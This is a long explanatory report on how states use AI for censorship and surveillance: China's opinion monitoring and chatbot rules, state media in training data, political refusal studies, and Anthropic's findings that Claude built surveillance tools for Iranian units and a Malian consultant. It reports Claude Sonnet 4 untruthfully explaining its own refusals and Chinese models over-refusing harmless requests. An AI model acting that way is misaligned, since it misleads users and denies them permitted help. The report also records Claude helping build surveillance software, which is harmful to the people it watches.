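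Chinese text is particularly hard to filter with word lists. *Lost in Pronunciation* (2025), a study of offensive rather than political language, points to the lack of clear boundaries between words, the many homonyms, and users' habit of disguising words with puns, dialect slang and mixed scripts. The remedies it lists include analysing context and intent, but also compiling dictionaries of euphemisms, so word lists still have a role. According to Global Voices, Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, expects a model trained on instructions like those in the leaked data to make control of information much more efficient and fine-grained.

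Companies that sell censorship software still leave the hard cases to people. Ryan and colleagues describe two Baidu products built on the company's Ernie models. The first estimates how likely an item is to break the rules and, depending on the result, blocks it, limits its spread or puts it in a queue. The second sends satire and coded speech to human reviewers and uses their decisions to train the models further. Baidu offers a version of the first product that customers can run on their own premises, which makes it attractive to state-linked customers. Tencent, the owner of WeChat, sells a similar service that can check nicknames, group messages and announcements in workplace chats.

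Reviewers' pay is low, usually 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840) in the job advertisements that Ryan and colleagues collected. The advertised duties often included telling engineers about the software's mistakes and new slang. In the CIVICUS interview *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting*, Fergus Ryan described the hunt for new allusions as a "relentless game of Whac-a-Mole".

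These advertisements show that companies pay people to correct the software, but not how often it makes mistakes. A model can miss a new pun or mistake an innocent remark for an allusion. Platforms have good reason to prefer the second mistake, because the state holds them responsible for what they let through, while users have no formal way to appeal a deletion. A model that is poor at recognizing satire may therefore still be useful to censors, who can accept that it will delete too much.

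Law is more hopeful because he thinks AI "cannot censor ideas it has never read". His example is the protesters who held up blank sheets of paper against China's strict COVID-19 measures. He also suggests that Chinese people on foreign platforms should write plainly instead of in puns, so that the state cannot collect the puns as training data. This would probably do little to hinder the censors, since their reviewers already gather puns from Chinese platforms.

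### Who buys opinion monitoring, and who sells it

Local governments, rather than the secret police, have been the main customers for opinion monitoring. They made up 57 per cent of clients, according to a 2013 newspaper report. China Media Project traces the industry to 2007, when parents searching for their missing children exposed a brick kiln complex in Shanxi province that had held more than 400 migrant workers, some of them children, in slave-like conditions. Anger spread online faster than the state could contain it. By 2008, state media, technology companies and universities were offering to detect such scandals early.

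A central directive in 2016 made government units at every level responsible for responding promptly to "public opinion incidents". *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a German Marshall Fund study based on company websites, procurement records and leaked files, credits the directive with increasing demand for opinion monitoring. Police and propaganda departments buy it, as do universities, courts, hospitals and tax bureaus. An incident that escalates can damage an official's career, so even a hospital has reason to pay someone to watch what people write about it.

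No single company dominates the market. Many sellers belong to state media, including *People's Daily* and the news agency Xinhua, and procurement records show that agencies hire many vendors, often local ones. Eefung, a company in Changsha, sells one product that follows news sites, another that gives early warnings from social networks, and a third that it says helps analysts write reports more than ten times as fast. TRS, a publicly traded company, names the Ministry of State Security among its customers. Military and intelligence units usually do not publish procurement details, so little is known about what they buy.

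GoLaxy, a Beijing company with ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is the company outsiders know best, because its internal documents leaked. Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security discovered and archived them, and the *New York Times* reported on them in August 2025. Much of the attention went to GoLaxy's plans to influence foreigners, but it had been selling opinion monitoring to Chinese officials and companies since at least 2009. Its advertising at the time used the 2008 scandal over contaminated Sanlu milk powder as an example of a crisis the system could help manage.

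The leaked files include a weekly report on online opinion in Taiwan that covered 634,448 items, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). The report dates from late 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek released its R1 model, so GoLaxy could already collect and count posts on a very large scale without R1.

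GoLaxy now claims that DeepSeek's models have made its monitoring more effective. Ohlberg reports that other companies build DeepSeek's R1 into their products or base their own models on it. The files also show that GoLaxy is experimenting with AI that comments on and likes posts by itself. Researchers who examined the fake accounts in the files found that they were at an early stage of development, and Ohlberg concludes that most such systems still depend on human operators.

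The industry also monitors foreign platforms, partly because Chinese citizens and the diaspora use them and a domestic scandal can start there. More and more local authorities, even in small cities with few international connections, want their suppliers to cover Western social media. This may explain why some of the Chinese users in OpenAI's reports wanted tools for scanning X and Facebook.

### DeepSeek in local government and the police

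Local governments across China adopted DeepSeek in 2025. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* includes a map of the departments using it. That October, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the state planning commission issued *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, which did not recommend any particular model or provider to government offices.

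Much of this use appears to be ordinary office work. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, made DeepSeek-R1 available to all its departments, and Global Times' *Local govt departments in China deploy DeepSeek models to aid govt work* quotes an official who calls it an "efficient assistant for government work". China Daily's *Ordos data bureau deploys DeepSeek-R1 model* reports that staff in the northern city of Ordos can use it to look up information and correct errors in documents. Both outlets are state media and have little reason to advertise surveillance, but these office uses are easy to believe. The number of offices with DeepSeek is therefore a very poor measure of how many use it to watch people.

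Ryan and colleagues collected announcements that do involve control of people. They differ in how much they say about the work:

- The police in Weiyuan County, Gansu province, wrote on WeChat in February 2025 that their platform with DeepSeek could analyse suspects' movements and the features of vehicles to help deploy officers.
- Fujian's prison administration said in March 2025 that it was using DeepSeek to build a "knowledge graph" of prisoners from their communications, family background and risk assessments, in order to predict trends and suggest ways of managing them.
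- Shanghai's prosecutors began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents in 2023 and added DeepSeek in March 2025. Their system reviews evidence and recommends sentences.
- iFlyTek, a company that began with speech recognition, had its Spark model in 89 judicial bodies by October 2024, including 28 courts.

The description of the Shanghai system is the most convincing because it includes a procedure that changes what prosecutors have to do. If the model recommends prosecution and the prosecutor does not want to prosecute, or it recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and complete an approval form. The more lenient choice creates extra work in both cases, which could make prosecutors harsher even though a human formally decides.

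The Weiyuan post is weaker evidence because it lists what a platform can do but describes no case in which officers used it. Following vehicles also does not require a language model, and neither does identifying a person on the street. In 2020, a police newspaper reported that the Hangzhou police's version of the "City Brain", a platform that combines data from across the city, had matched a man on the street to a wanted fugitive, and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes. That system used older technology. The city announced in February 2025 that it had added DeepSeek-R1 to the City Brain, but it has said only that the model helps to process data.

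A leaked tracking platform described in Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) had recorded Sophia Yan, a former China correspondent for the *Telegraph*, 78 times at a single intersection and mapped her associates. Cameras and databases can do this without generative AI. Ryan and colleagues think generative AI in city surveillance is at a fairly early stage, and that it is probably most useful for handling large amounts of data and guiding officials towards quick action.

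Other documents describe systems that may not exist yet. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* reports on patents, and on a proposal from the Fujian Police Academy to detect unusual build-ups of people that might become "mass incidents", the official term for protests and riots. *How Does DeepSeek Empower the Modernization of Public Security Work* (Lin, 2025), a paper from China's main police university, argues for DeepSeek by comparing traditional and modern police work in two cases. The cases illustrate a use, but two are too few to show that it works in general.

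Procurement records are better evidence than patents because they show that someone has decided to spend money. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* finds that the armed forces have adopted DeepSeek more visibly than the police, with some pilots under way. There is less evidence about Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The police official's drafts on ChatGPT mentioned trials of Qwen2.5, but the police and prison announcements above name DeepSeek.

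Chinese officials have installed language models, and some prosecutors and prison staff say they use them in decisions about people. There is much less evidence that these models predict unrest or follow suspects. Vendors have reason to exaggerate because they want sales, and so do local officials who want to look modern, especially since Beijing's "AI+" programme calls for the technology throughout government. Ohlberg advises against either exaggerating or underestimating the industry's impact.

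### Monitoring Uyghur and Tibetan

Developers trained most Chinese models mainly on Mandarin and English text, so the state is less able to monitor citizens who use other languages. China has about 12 million Uyghurs, 6 million Tibetans and 6 million Mongolians, though not all of them speak or read their group's language. Companies have little commercial reason to build models for these languages. ByteDance cut off Uyghur livestreams, which gave officials no information about what the speakers were thinking.

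To monitor such a language properly, software has to recognise its script in pictures and its speech in videos, then either translate the words or classify them directly. It also needs enough cultural information to distinguish, for example, a folk song lyric from a political slogan. Translating everything into Chinese first is the cheapest option, but also the most likely to lose allusions.

In 2023 the education ministry set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing to develop language models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. Its stated aim is to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would combine monitoring, early warning and decision-making, and process text, pictures, emoticons and video. A second centre at the university has received funding to detect and track public-opinion topics across Tibetan and Chinese. The Tibet branch of the phone company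 China Mobile sought bids in September 2025 to move a Tibetan model onto Chinese-made Huawei chips. Tibetan Review's *China developing AI surveillance systems in minority languages* (2025) reports that China announced the launch of a Tibetan language model that November, though the model still had to be registered.

*Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (Wang, Jo and Mimno, 2025) compared six Chinese and four Western open-weight models on 21 language variants. All ten models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The two groups had almost the same strengths and weaknesses across languages, with a correlation of 0.93, and the Chinese models were better only in Mandarin. The Chinese models handled French and German well but sometimes could not even identify Uyghur or Kazakh.

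Larger models do much better. *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,663 questions in Tibetan, Uyghur and Mongolian. Several of the researchers belong to the second Minzu University centre, but they present the test as a way to bring digital technology to speakers of these languages. Two of the tasks are close to what a monitoring office needs. In one, the model sorted texts into seven subjects and was scored on the percentage it got right. In the other, it answered open questions about the minority's culture. Two other models marked the answers, and the researchers converted the marks to a scale from 0 to 100.

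| Model | Sorting, Tibetan | Sorting, Uyghur | Culture, Tibetan | Culture, Uyghur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87 | 86 | 43 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 84 | 48 | 55 |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | 74 | 84 | 18 | 49 |
| Qwen3-Max | 76 | 79 | 15 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60 | 75 | 30 | 38 |

An office could use either Chinese model for a rough first sort of Uyghur texts if it accepted that the model would missort about one in four or five. Mongolian in its traditional script was much harder. DeepSeek sorted only 27 per cent of those texts correctly, compared with about 14 per cent for guessing among the seven subjects. But DeepSeek scored highest of the 14 models at translating between Tibetan and Chinese, so translating texts before sorting them is more practical than its sorting score suggests.

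The low culture scores matter more for finding dissent, because religious and historical references are an obvious way to hint at it. The researchers used a Gemini model to help write the culture questions, and used Gemini and Claude to mark the answers, so the test may favour those two. However, their marks agreed fairly well with those of human experts. All the models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

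Ryan and colleagues were therefore right that DeepSeek was weak in these languages, but it still has some use in them and may improve. Their report mentions a 2025 government service platform from DeepSeek for the border city of Khorgos that can respond in Uyghur and Kazakh. But answering routine questions is much easier than recognising a veiled complaint, and Chinese companies were still advertising in 2025 for human censors who could read Uyghur or Tibetan.

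A new law has also given officials more to look for. China's legislature adopted the Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress on 12 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s New Ethnic Unity Law*, and it took effect in mid-2026. The law bans acts that "undermine ethnic unity or create ethnic division", but Amnesty International's *China* (2026) notes that it does not define these terms. It also requires schools, media outlets and businesses to promote a shared national identity and expands teaching in Mandarin, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *The Global Implications of China’s “Ethnic Unity” Law*.

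A ban on something as vague as "ethnic division" is hard to turn into a word list but easy to put into a prompt. An office could describe the term in a sentence or two, much as the author of the leaked prompt described "social developments", and a model would check every post it received against that description. Whoever wrote the description would in effect decide which posts the ban covered. Over time, more schooling in Mandarin may reduce the state's need for Uyghur and Tibetan models, because more people will write in a language that its software already handles well.

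According to Amnesty International, senior officials confirmed on 24 June 2026 that they consider parts of the law to apply outside China. More than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey. The Minzu University laboratory's plans for collecting and analysing online opinion include countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The laboratory's published description does not distinguish between the Chinese citizens it would monitor and foreigners who speak the same language.

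## Chatbots that give citizens the state's version

A government that shapes chatbots' answers can reach people who would never read a party newspaper. It can shape the answers openly, by making rules for the companies that run the chatbots. It can also shape them indirectly, perhaps without meaning to, because models learn from text on the internet and some governments control a lot of that text.

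### China's rules for public chatbots

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. By November 2025, providers had done this for 611 services and 306 apps, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Slovak research institute CEIAS.

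A national standard contains the details. DeepSeek, Baidu and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security were among those that helped to draft the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect that November. It lists 31 safety risks. Violating core socialist values is one category, alongside discrimination and commercial offences. Under the standard and the registration process that CEIAS describes, a developer has to control the model at several stages:

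1. Choosing data. The developer checks a random sample from each source, and may not use the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It must also filter whatever it keeps.
2. Training. The developer can train the model further on examples that annotators have prepared for this purpose. It can also keep a bank of questions likely to produce forbidden answers, and test the model again after every update.
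3. Testing before launch. The developer submits a set of 2,000 questions. The model has to deal acceptably with at least 90 per cent of them, either by refusing or by answering within approved limits. It may wrongly refuse no more than 5 per cent of the harmless ones.
4. Running the service. The developer maintains a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which is not public.

The 5 per cent rule for data probably affects some foreign sources much more than others. A newspaper that mostly covers business and sport might pass, but a human rights organisation's website almost certainly would not.

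The limit on wrong refusals stops a developer from blocking everything. But the companies most likely write the harmless questions themselves, as CEIAS points out, so a chatbot can pass and still refuse ordinary questions that come close to a sensitive subject. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) report that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall. They suspect the reason was a nearby rock inscription praising Mao.

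The 90 per cent requirement applies to the model's own output, before any other software processes it, so a developer can't train a model freely and rely on a filter to hide the results. This also affects people outside China, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the restrictions its developer trained into it. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Naseh and colleagues in which DeepSeek-R1's censorship persisted across languages and carried over to other models trained on its output. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a "Chinese government alignment" feature, a pattern of internal activity linked to official positions, in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

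Filters then catch some of what remains. When users asked Baidu's Ernie Bot certain questions, for example, it suggested changing the subject, and the earlier conversation then disappeared from their history.

The regulator checks whether companies comply. Between April and July 2025 it ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology", then reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. The standard's English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

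### What Chinese models answer

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. The questions covered events that had been censored on social media, and the subjects of Human Rights Watch reports and of Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The highest rate for any American model was 2.8 per cent.

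The wrong answers may do more harm than the refusals, because users can see a refusal but may not notice an error. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. A student who has never heard of Liu might believe this. Another answer, about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall and described the government as managing the internet "in accordance with the law".

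The rules may have caused this, but Pan and Xu say their evidence doesn't prove it. Another possible cause is that the Chinese models learned from Chinese text, which already lacks much of what censors remove. If that were the whole explanation, the language of the question should matter a great deal. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two countries' models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't explain it either. ChatGLM refused least of the Chinese models and was the only one tested in a version released before the 2023 measures took effect. But it also came out of a university and may have been more open for that reason. The study is also limited by the age of its Chinese models, three of which date from 2023.

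In April 2026, CEIAS tested newer models with questions about other countries. It asked DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 the same 40 questions about each of 37 places, on subjects from food to political opposition. When asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi began with Australia but soon moved on to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. Whether an answer drifted like this depended on the topic, and hardly at all on whether the country was friendly to China.

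On the ten most sensitive topics, China's official positions substantially displaced the answer in 24 per cent of cases in English and 59 per cent in Mandarin. GLM-5 had the largest gap, with 8 per cent in English and 62 per cent in Mandarin, while Qwen's rate was about 14 per cent in both. This could have a considerable effect on readers in China, because people often judge their own government by comparing it with others, and someone who asks in Mandarin how a foreign government treats its opposition may get a statement of Beijing's principles instead of an answer.

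These percentages are rougher than Pan and Xu's. Claude scored the answers, and each model received each question only once per language. The questions also went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models hosted by various companies, so a person using Kimi's own app might get different answers.

Unlike a censored newspaper, a chatbot can also help people do things. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same political requests, changing only whether they were set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. Another experiment varied whether a request would help people organise and whether it supported or opposed the government. Whether it would help people organise had more effect on refusals, and Chinese models often refused to help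 even with peaceful gatherings in support of the government.

This resembles what King, Pan and Roberts found about Chinese censors, who worried more about collective action than about complaints. But the models also refused some criticism unrelated to organising. Liu and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Tolerating criticism gives a government useful information, but it gives a chatbot company only the risk of punishment, so the company is safer refusing too much.

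Western and Russian models leave out political information, as Chinese models do. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from all three groups about political figures in six languages. They found refusals or omissions in all three groups, mostly tailored to the audience in the provider's own country.

### State media in everyone's training data

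American companies do not have to follow China's content rules, but their models learn from text that the Chinese state helped to write. The main research on this indirect influence is *State media control influences large language models*, a set of six connected studies by Waight, Yang and colleagues, published in *Nature* in May 2026. Yang is the political scientist who argued that repression leaves a state with less honest text for its own monitoring software. Here, the same control over the media helps the state because it leaves plenty of official text for other people's models to learn from.

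The researchers first collected text that they knew the state had coordinated: 530,694 newspaper articles that they could trace to central government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They compared these with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web pages of the kind developers use to train language models. For each pair of documents, they measured the overlap in five-word sequences on a scale from 0 (none in common) to 1 (the same sequences in the same proportions), and counted 0.2 or more as a match. The threshold is low because web pages also contain advertisements and menus.

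About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese collection, which is about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked *People's Daily* and similar sites would still collect most of this text from pages that had copied it.

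OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of it in their models. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave the models the first ten words of each and checked whether they produced something very close to the other ten. The models did this for 3 to almost 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. A model is very unlikely to do this unless the phrases, or copies of them, were in its training data.

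The third study tested whether such text changes what a model says about politics. It gave additional training to Llama 2 13b, a small open-weight model that had been trained on very little Chinese. Different versions received scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects, or ordinary Chinese web pages. When asked questions in Chinese, the version trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model did almost 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the version trained on the most scripted news called China a democracy.

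This is the only part of the research in which anyone changed the training data, so it is the best evidence that the text itself has an effect. It probably exaggerates the size of that effect, because later training data tends to influence models more, and Llama was trained on the scripted news after nearly everything else. In a commercial model, the same articles would be mixed with trillions of other words.

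The fourth study therefore tested commercial models. If Chinese-language training text contains more official material than English text, the same model's answers should be more favourable to Beijing in Chinese. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, translated to hide the language of the original question. On questions about China, they picked the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time. On other questions the figure was 52.8 per cent, about what they would get by guessing.

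The researchers also used language models as judges. GPT-4o judged the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and Claude Opus judged those from Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. The share was 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 for GPT-4o, 68.8 for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 for Claude Opus. These results changed little when the researchers corrected for the judges' errors using a sample that people had labelled. Larger models were more affected, so the problem does not seem to disappear as models get better. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions about Xi or the Party that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

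A simpler explanation for these results is that people writing in Chinese might be more positive about China anyway. The third study partly addresses this, since scripted news had a stronger effect than other Chinese text. The sixth study also helps, because it looked beyond China to 37 countries where at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of the national language live, so that one government's media policy could dominate what exists in that language. The researchers asked four commercial models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the local language. The less free a country's media, the more the local-language answers favoured its government. In the countries with the freest media, the language made little difference or the local answers were slightly more critical.

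This is a correlation, and countries with controlled media differ from free ones in many other ways. But the pattern held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language, and it did not appear when the questions were about the United States or China instead of the country concerned.

The percentages in these studies show how often one answer was more favourable than another, so a slightly warmer adjective counts as much as a complete reversal. For comparison, the researchers found that DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99 per cent of questions, in both languages. Direct control over a developer therefore seems to have a more consistent effect than official text on the open web.

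Waight and colleagues did not test in any of their six studies whether reading these answers changes people's minds, though they cite other research showing that chatbots can be persuasive. They also think the influence on AI has so far been unintentional. The Chinese state wrote its scripts to persuade newspaper readers. Now that the effect is public, governments have a reason to produce such text for models deliberately. State media can also afford to leave their articles free to copy, while many independent newspapers charge for theirs or sue AI companies for using them.

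The models in the main experiments are now old, but Waight and colleagues repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies with models that were current when the paper came out. Since China blocks ChatGPT, the Chinese speakers most exposed to the effect live abroad, including exiles. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, which found censorship bias in every model it tested, warns of this export of domestic information control to the diaspora. In countries such as Vietnam or Turkmenistan, the people affected would be those who ask an American chatbot about their government in their own language.

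### A Ugandan chatbot built on Qwen

Waight and colleagues expect institutional influence to be strongest in languages that are rare in the training data and spoken mostly in one country. Uganda has more than 40 languages, and commercial chatbots handle many of them badly or not at all. In October 2025 the country launched Sunflower, a model for translating and writing in local languages, which the non-profit Sunbird AI developed with the government. In *Uganda launches an Artificial Intelligence (AI) language model*, Uganda's Ministry of ICT and National Guidance called it a model built "by Ugandans, for Ugandans", though it is a version of Alibaba's Qwen-3 with further training.

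China Media Project asked Sunflower each question three times in Luganda. Some of its answers about China were balanced, including those on Taiwanese history, but others denied that Xi Jinping was a dictator and called China a democracy with Chinese characteristics. Those views might have come from Qwen.

Sunflower's answer about Uganda's members of parliament is harder to explain that way. The members set their own salaries, which are among the highest in the world, and this has angered many Ugandans. Qwen's own models readily mention the controversy, but Sunflower answered that the salaries reflected how hard the members work and the need to attract talented people.

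So the softer answer seems to have come from changes made after Alibaba released Qwen, or from the use of Luganda. The government, Sunbird's partner since 2023, could have asked for it, but China Media Project found no evidence of such a request. Sunbird may also have trained the model on official documents because little other text exists in these languages, which could have produced the softer answer without anyone intending it. The finding rests on a handful of questions, and one flattering answer about salaries is far from a censorship system. The case does show that a country no longer needs a company like Alibaba of its own to have a national chatbot, because it can download an existing model and retrain it. A government that wanted flattering answers in a language with few other chatbots could get them cheaply this way.

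### Refusing to criticise governments that punish criticism

A model can also favour a government by declining to help its critics. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies for this in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026, it asked them for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States).

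The models refused 14 per cent of these requests about the permissive places and 34 per cent about the restrictive ones. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places (%) | Refusals, restrictive places (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
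| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |

The Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT figures in a separate breakdown for Taiwan are inconsistent with these, apparently because the Board swapped some of the names.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. It wrote none against Xi Jinping, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or the king of Thailand, and sometimes responded that it did not produce such material about any political leader. That was untrue, and the Board warns that models' explanations of their own behaviour are generally unreliable. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, although the requests came from Australia, where that law does not apply.

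The Board could not determine why the models refused, or whether they were obeying these governments. A developer may have trained its model to avoid putting people in danger, and handing out a flyer against the Thai king in Bangkok is more dangerous than handing out one against King Charles in London. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits that explanation. But it does not explain why Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 per cent of requests about Taiwan, a democracy that protects political speech, compared with 7.5 per cent for the other permissive places. The model may have learned that Taiwan is a sensitive subject without learning who considers it sensitive.

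When the models gave an opinion, they were less likely to recommend supporting repressive governments than permissive ones. But they were also more likely to advise against protesting against repressive governments, usually because of the legal risk or physical danger. An activist may find that advice sensible or may already have decided to accept the risk. Either way, the government gains a little from its harshness, because treating protesters worse strengthens the argument for staying at home.

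The Board asked only in English, and deliberately tested the underlying models without the settings of a consumer app. Providers have replaced several of these models since March. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested models including the newer Claude Opus 5 with requests involving 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. Claude complied with 83 per cent of these requests and 70 per cent of those involving benign claims. The task differs from writing a flyer against Xi, but the results suggest that at least this newer model does not avoid criticism of China as such.

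## Surveillance systems built with Claude for Iran, Mali and a private vendor

In the Chinese surveillance cases, Claude mainly read articles and posts and wrote reports about them. Two Iranian security units and a consultant for Mali's intelligence service used it more to write software, and a commercial surveillance vendor seems to have used it for both kinds of work. If the provider discovers the activity and closes an office's account, the office can no longer get reports from Claude, but it can keep using software Claude has already written.

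### Arman, a case file with an "action" tab

Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units in Iran, which it tracks together as GTG-34007. Anthropic has high confidence that both were associated with paramilitary domestic security bodies, but does not name them. The units produced work for state security customers, responded to requests from senior officials and vetted candidates for official posts.

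The two units shared no code or staff, but both entered what they collected into the same case-management system, called "Arman". Provincial units feed records into its central infrastructure. A person's file held their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab labelled "action". Anthropic does not explain what officers entered under that tab, which could have ranged from an arrest to a decision to keep watching. The entry for beliefs suggests that the system was not limited to tracking crimes.

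Arman existed before Claude worked on it. One unit gave Claude the source code of the back end, which stores and retrieves data, and had it build a web front end, the pages officers use. The code is better evidence that Arman is real than a sales brochure would be, because hardly anyone writes a working back end just to impress a customer. It shows what a file can hold, but not how many files exist or how complete they are. Press coverage does not supply those details. *Anthropic Disrupts Iran's Use Of Claude To Spread Propaganda, Spy On Dissidents*, Bezhan's article for the broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, attributes the findings to Anthropic.

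Both units also independently used Claude to fix the same technical and usability problems in Arman. Such work would be harmless in most government offices, but officers tend to leave files half empty when a system is awkward to use, so these fixes could increase what the state knows about people without any new surveillance.

The larger unit had seven departments and offices across Iran's provinces. It claimed to keep a database of Iranians' identity records and to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 people in a single year. Anthropic does not say what counted as a profile or how many profiles involved Claude. If the figure is accurate, the unit profiled about 17 people a day in a country of roughly 90 million. That is far too few to screen the whole population, which suggests that the unit had some reason for picking the people it profiled.

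This unit also used Claude to analyze 155,216 tweets, which would take one person about eleven working weeks to read at ten seconds each. The unit mapped who interacted with whom and asked Claude to assess what the unit regarded as opposition sentiment. The analysis identified 39 opposition and diaspora accounts, which the unit selected for monitoring. It is unclear whether the unit learned much, because the accounts may have included prominent exiles it already knew about.

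The other unit, based in Qom, relied on Claude for its engineering. Its main product was a Firefox extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that collected users' identities in bulk from major social networks. Anthropic writes that a member of the unit used the extension for this, which leaves it unclear whether ordinary Iranians ever installed it. The disguise would make most sense if they did, but it could also have hidden the extension's purpose from anyone who inspected the unit's browsers.

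The unit built other tools with Claude. One identified the people behind messenger accounts, and another matched phone numbers to identities. The unit also built a fake web page for obtaining national ID details and a bot that filed mass complaints on Telegram. Several of these tools connected online accounts with legal identities. Other operators then used them to surveil and profile Iranians.

Claude refused explicit requests to profile people or write propaganda, but the safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software. Another user at the same location as one of the units was making propaganda with cloned voices.

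Besides GTG-34007, Anthropic found another Iranian account, GTG-30005, whose user collected information on US naval forces and also developed software for Iranian state systems. Claude designed components for a domestic mass-surveillance platform. These combined licence-plate recognition with the interception of mobile phone identifiers, and could show which phone was travelling in which car. The user also built software to analyse the 244 members of a private Telegram group, using data exported the same day. Anthropic does not say who the members were or whether this work was connected with Arman.

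### One consultant and 25 million SIM cards

In Mali, a single subscriber used Claude to build a surveillance platform called "Lakana 360". It was meant to monitor about 25 million SIM cards, roughly one for every inhabitant, on all three of the country's national mobile networks. Anthropic, which tracks the case as GTG-50027, thinks the subscriber was probably an independent consultant in Bamako, the capital, working with the state intelligence service, the Agence Nationale de la Sécurité d'État (ANSE).

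The lowest layer of the platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls. Other parts use this material to:

- recognise people by voice when they change SIM cards
- flag people who use encryption or a VPN
- infer that a secret meeting has taken place
- keep watch lists of individuals tied to particular areas
- match people against the national biometric civil registry and other state records.

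Voice recognition would do the most to defeat ordinary precautions. An activist who buys a new SIM card in a cousin's name is hard to follow by number alone, but voice recognition would identify them again after a call or two if it works. The flags for encryption and secret meetings are probably much less reliable, because popular messaging apps encrypt messages by default and people also gather for weddings and funerals. These flags could produce the same flood of false alarms that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe for predictions of dissent.

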